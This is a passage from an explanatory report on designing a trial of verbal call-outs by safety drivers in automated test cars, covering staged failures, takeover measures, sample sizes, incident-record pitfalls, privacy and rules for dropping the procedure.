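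Staged failures should be rare enough to surprise drivers. In *Bimodal Trust*, Kamaraj, Lee and colleagues gave people six reliable drives in a simulated automated car before an error in the last drive. A company could stage four failures in two hours, most of them in the second hour, and vary the gaps between them. A good test car fails far less often than that, so drivers would probably respond more slowly on a real shift than in the trial.

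In a trial, the car should fail without warning. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time*, which covers 51 studies, found that takeover alerts cut takeover times by about 65%, so a trial with alerts would test drivers on a much easier task.

The staff who stage the failures should follow a script or let software trigger the failures. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took Dutch driving assessors through traffic jams in a car that only seemed to drive itself. One of the four experimenters issued non-urgent takeover requests relatively often, while the others more often let the situation escalate until the assessors took over unprompted. If staff in a call-out trial differed like this, the company could mistake the effect of their habits for an effect of talking.

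A simulator lets a company repeat dangerous events safely and easily, but according to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. A company could compare the three conditions in a simulator and then repeat the most important events on a track with fewer drivers.

### Counting missed and late takeovers

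The main result should be the share of staged failures in which the driver took over too late or not at all. The company has to define "too late" before the trial. At 30 mph, gentle braking has to start about 45 metres from the obstacle and firm braking about 13 metres from it. A driver who sees the car pass the first point without slowing therefore has 2.4 seconds to start braking firmly. After that, the car will hit the obstacle unless the driver brakes even harder or steers around it.

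A small change in average response time can have a large effect on this measure. Suppose silent drivers brake an average of 1.5 seconds after the 45-metre point, and their times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one second. About 19% would brake too late. If call-outs made everyone 0.4 seconds faster, about 10% would brake too late.

Takeover time is a useful second measure, but the company should publish the full distribution as well as the average, because the slowest responses cause the crashes. It also has to decide how to count drivers who never respond. Leaving them out would make a procedure that causes misses look better than it is.

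How much drivers talk shows only whether they followed the instructions. The trained speakers in the 2017 Nottingham experiment gave the commentary they were asked for and still responded late. Drivers' ratings of their own alertness are not an adequate test either, as the train drivers showed. Schmidt, Schrauf and colleagues (2009), in *Drivers’ misjudgement of vigilance state during prolonged monotonous daytime driving*, found a clearer mismatch on real roads. After about three hours, drivers reported feeling more alert, while their reaction times, brain activity and heart rate all indicated that their vigilance was still falling. Schmidt, Kincses and colleagues (2007), in *Assessing Drivers’ Vigilance State During Monotonous Driving*, had earlier found that ratings improved late in a drive but performance did not.

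Asking for a rating can also spoil the trial. In *The short-term effect of verbally assessing drivers' state on vigilance indices* (Schmidt, Schrauf and colleagues, 2011), an investigator talked to drivers for about a minute every 20 minutes to ask how they felt. The conversation made them more alert for up to two minutes. A silent driver who has just answered such questions is no longer a fair comparison, so the company should collect ratings after the drive or well away from any staged failure.

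The drivers will know which condition they are in, but the people scoring the results don't have to. They can watch the video with the sound off and mark each takeover as timely, late, missed or unnecessary.

### How many drivers the trial needs

Suppose the company wants to detect a difference of 0.4 seconds in takeover time, about the delay that Young and colleagues measured in trained speakers. It also wants 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of drivers in each group is:

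2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² ÷ (difference)²

If takeover times have a standard deviation of one second, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 1 ÷ 0.16, or 98 drivers per group. The 7.84 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, where 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and 0.84 from the power. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many drivers, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

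| Design | What it can detect | Drivers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups | 0.4 seconds in takeover time | 98 per group, 294 in all |
| Separate groups | 0.2 seconds in takeover time | 392 per group, 1,176 in all |
| Separate groups, one failure each | A fall in late takeovers from 19% to 10% | About 240 per group, 720 in all |
| Every driver in all three conditions | 0.4 seconds in takeover time | About 49 in all |

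Comparing how often drivers take over late requires more drivers than comparing their takeover times, because a yes-or-no result carries less information than a time. Staging several failures per driver helps, but four failures for one driver provide less information than one failure for each of four drivers, since some people are slow every time. If each driver faces four failures and the correlation between one person's results is a modest 0.2, about 96 drivers per group would be enough.

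Few companies could spare 294 safety drivers, so several might have to run the trial together. They should start with a small pilot to measure how much their own drivers' times vary. If the standard deviation were 1.5 seconds instead of 1 second, each group would need about 220 people. Testing all three pairs of conditions requires a stricter significance threshold, which raises the original 98 per group to about 131.

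### Using the same drivers three times

A within-driver design, in which everyone tries all three conditions, needs so many fewer people because it compares each driver with themselves. Someone who is always slow no longer makes one group look worse than another. The size of the reduction depends on how consistent people are. The figure of 49 drivers assumes a correlation of 0.5 between a driver's times in different conditions. The trial would need 20 drivers if the correlation were 0.8 and 79 if it were 0.2.

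The drawback is that people get faster with practice. Bazilinskyy and colleagues cite on-road studies in which people took over faster with each ride. Across takeover experiments, people have typically responded about a second faster the second time than the first, more than twice the difference this trial is designed to detect. If everyone drove in silence first and made call-outs second, the call-outs would look helpful even if they did some harm.

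Varying the order prevents this. Three conditions can come in six orders, so with 54 drivers, nine would follow each order. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the order of nine takeover scenarios, gave people a ten-minute practice drive and randomised when each takeover request came. But the requests came within a minute of the automation starting, which is far too soon to test the effects of boredom.

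Changing the order of the conditions can't remove every effect of practice. A driver who gives continuous commentary on Monday may keep searching for hazards in the same way during Tuesday's silent drive, which would make driving in silence look safer than it is. Drivers who have been through one staged failure will also expect more failures. Leaving a week between sessions and moving the staged events should help. The company should also compare the three conditions using only each driver's first session. With 18 drivers in each condition, that comparison would be imprecise, but if its result went in the opposite direction from the full comparison, that would be a warning that earlier sessions had affected later ones.

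### Why incident records can mislead

A company can't tell whether call-outs work just by checking whether drivers were making them when things went wrong. It also needs to know how often drivers were silent when nothing went wrong. According to the ATSB, Queensland Rail found that drivers had not used commentary in at least 67% of the cases in 2017 when a train passed a red signal. If drivers were silent just as often when they stopped at red signals, that figure wouldn't be evidence for commentary.

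In a hypothetical million occasions when a call-out was due, there were 100 failures, 67 of them without a call-out. The table shows three possibilities for the occasions without a failure.

| Share of all occasions without a call-out | Failures per 100,000 without call-outs | Failures per 100,000 with call-outs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 20.3 | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| 67% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 1 |
| 90% | 7.4 | 33.0 | 0.23 |

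The ratio of the failure rate without call-outs to the rate with them is (0.67 ÷ 0.33) divided by the odds that a call-out was missing in normal driving. Those odds can't be found from the incident records alone. If drivers were silent a third of the time, failures were about four times as common without call-outs. If they were silent 90% of the time, failures were more than four times as common with call-outs.

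Queensland Rail didn't know how often its drivers used commentary, and the ATSB warns that without this figure, any firm conclusion about the technique would be tenuous. Some of the incident reports also failed to record whether the driver had been using it. In an earlier set of 13 incidents, none of the drivers said they had, but this could have happened even if commentary made no difference. If drivers used it only 10% of the time, there would be a 25% chance that none of the 13 had been using it.

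A company that records its cabins can measure the missing figure, but the ratio could be high even if the call-outs did nothing, because busy or distracted drivers may both stop talking and make more mistakes. Comparing similar junctions at similar times of day would reduce this problem, but only randomly assigning drivers to talk or stay silent would remove it.

The procedure can also distort the count. The example rule for 30 mph streets requires silence in the last seconds before a hazard, so an investigator who listened only to those seconds would find silence before nearly every failure, even if every driver had followed the rule. The investigator should instead check whether a call was due earlier and whether the driver made it.

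### Checking call-outs on ordinary shifts

Once drivers start using the procedure, the company needs to know how many of the required calls they make, when they make them and whether they use the right words. Staff can take a random sample of cues from different drivers and shifts, then listen to the recording of each one. If drivers made 80% of the calls in a sample of 200 cues, the estimate would be accurate to within about six percentage points. Staff should find some of the cues by watching the video, because the car's log leaves out any traffic light or pedestrian that the car failed to detect.

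Software can transcribe the audio, but people still have to check the transcript. Bazilinskyy and colleagues used the speech recognition program Whisper, which sometimes produced repetitive text when nobody was speaking. They removed this text with another program, then reviewed every recording by hand. They also excluded two of their ten participants because of audio problems. A gap in the transcript may therefore be due to an equipment problem, and a company shouldn't treat it as a missed call until someone has listened to the recording.

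Gaze cameras can catch long looks at a phone, but not the kind of delay that talking caused in the Nottingham experiments.

Vehicle logs record braking and steering precisely. A company should use these records to time takeovers, because drivers often act before the automation switches off. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 people using driver-assistance systems on real roads. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had started to act before the system disengaged.

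A test should also keep measuring after the takeover, because a driver can take over promptly and still brake too gently. Wang and Zhou looked at 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

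Counting takeovers would be misleading. Wang and Zhou analyzed only 6,206 of their clips, after reviewers watched the video and removed planned turns, lane changes, stops at lights and unclear cases. Wang and Zhou studied ordinary drivers, but safety drivers also take over for reasons unrelated to a mistake by the car. If takeovers fell after a company introduced call-outs, the drivers might have been supervising better, missing more failures or driving a simpler route.

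### Privacy and performing for the recorder

A microphone that runs all shift will also record private conversations, such as crew members talking about their families. The company should tell crews what it records, who can listen and when it deletes the files. It could keep only a few seconds of audio around each cue, unless there is an incident. Bazilinskyy and colleagues ran their transcription on a laptop instead of sending the audio elsewhere, and removed names, private details and conversations unrelated to driving.

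People may also behave differently when they know someone is checking, so the ATSB recommends using data from normal operations instead of observed drives. When Queensland Rail later used train data recorders to check four other driving rules, compliance ranged from 55% to 99%, whereas the practical assessments the ATSB had reviewed were almost all perfect. Lenient assessors may explain some of that difference. The recorder data also had limits, because staff did not check the data against video and sometimes had to assume which signals the driver had seen.

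Safety drivers are on camera throughout the shift, so the company has no unrecorded driving for comparison. It can still look for signs that drivers are making calls for the sake of the recording, such as making nearly every call in the first month but far fewer by the sixth, or speaking more on days when they expect a review. If drivers make every call correctly but don't respond any sooner to staged failures, they may be saying the words without using them to check the car.

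Staff who review recordings of calls to improve the procedure should not also use them to discipline drivers for missed calls. Drivers may also dislike a procedure that helps them. The train drivers in Robinson and colleagues' trial mostly thought the questions had helped them, but clearly did not want to be asked them on real journeys. If safety drivers feel the same about call-outs, the company will learn more by asking them why than by enforcing the procedure.

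### When to change or drop the call-outs

The company should decide before the trial which results would make it change the procedure, because it will be tempted to explain away bad ones afterwards. The thresholds below are only examples.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| More than one call in ten lasts over 1.5 seconds | Shorten the wording |
| More than one call in ten starts less than five seconds from the hazard | Use an earlier cue, or remove the cue if drivers can't see the hazard sooner |
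| Late takeovers cluster in the two seconds after a call starts | Move the call earlier and test again; drop it if the delay remains |
| Unnecessary takeovers rise and late ones do not fall | Drop the call-outs |
| Drivers miss more failures, or take over late more often, than in silence | Suspend the call-outs, and drop them unless a revised version does better |
| The trial rules out a worthwhile benefit | Drop the call-outs |

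Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there is none. Suppose 49 drivers try both silence and call-outs, and are 0.1 seconds faster on average with call-outs. Under the earlier assumptions, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.38 seconds faster to 0.18 seconds slower. If the company had decided that only a gain of at least 0.4 seconds would justify the training and effort, it could drop the call-outs. If it would accept a smaller gain, it would need to test more drivers.

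The company also shouldn't keep checking the results and stop as soon as they look good. Testing five times at the usual 5% threshold raises the chance of a false finding to about 14%. One planned check halfway through is reasonable, with a strict threshold for declaring success and a looser one for stopping because of harm. The harm threshold is looser because continuing with a harmful procedure could lead to a crash, while an unnecessary halt wastes some time.

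Even if drivers take over in time in all of 100 staged failures, the true rate of late or missed takeovers could be as high as 3%. The company should therefore keep staging occasional failures on a track after it introduces the procedure. If a driver misses a real hazard while making a call, the company should immediately suspend that cue for all drivers and review the recording before deciding whether to bring it back.
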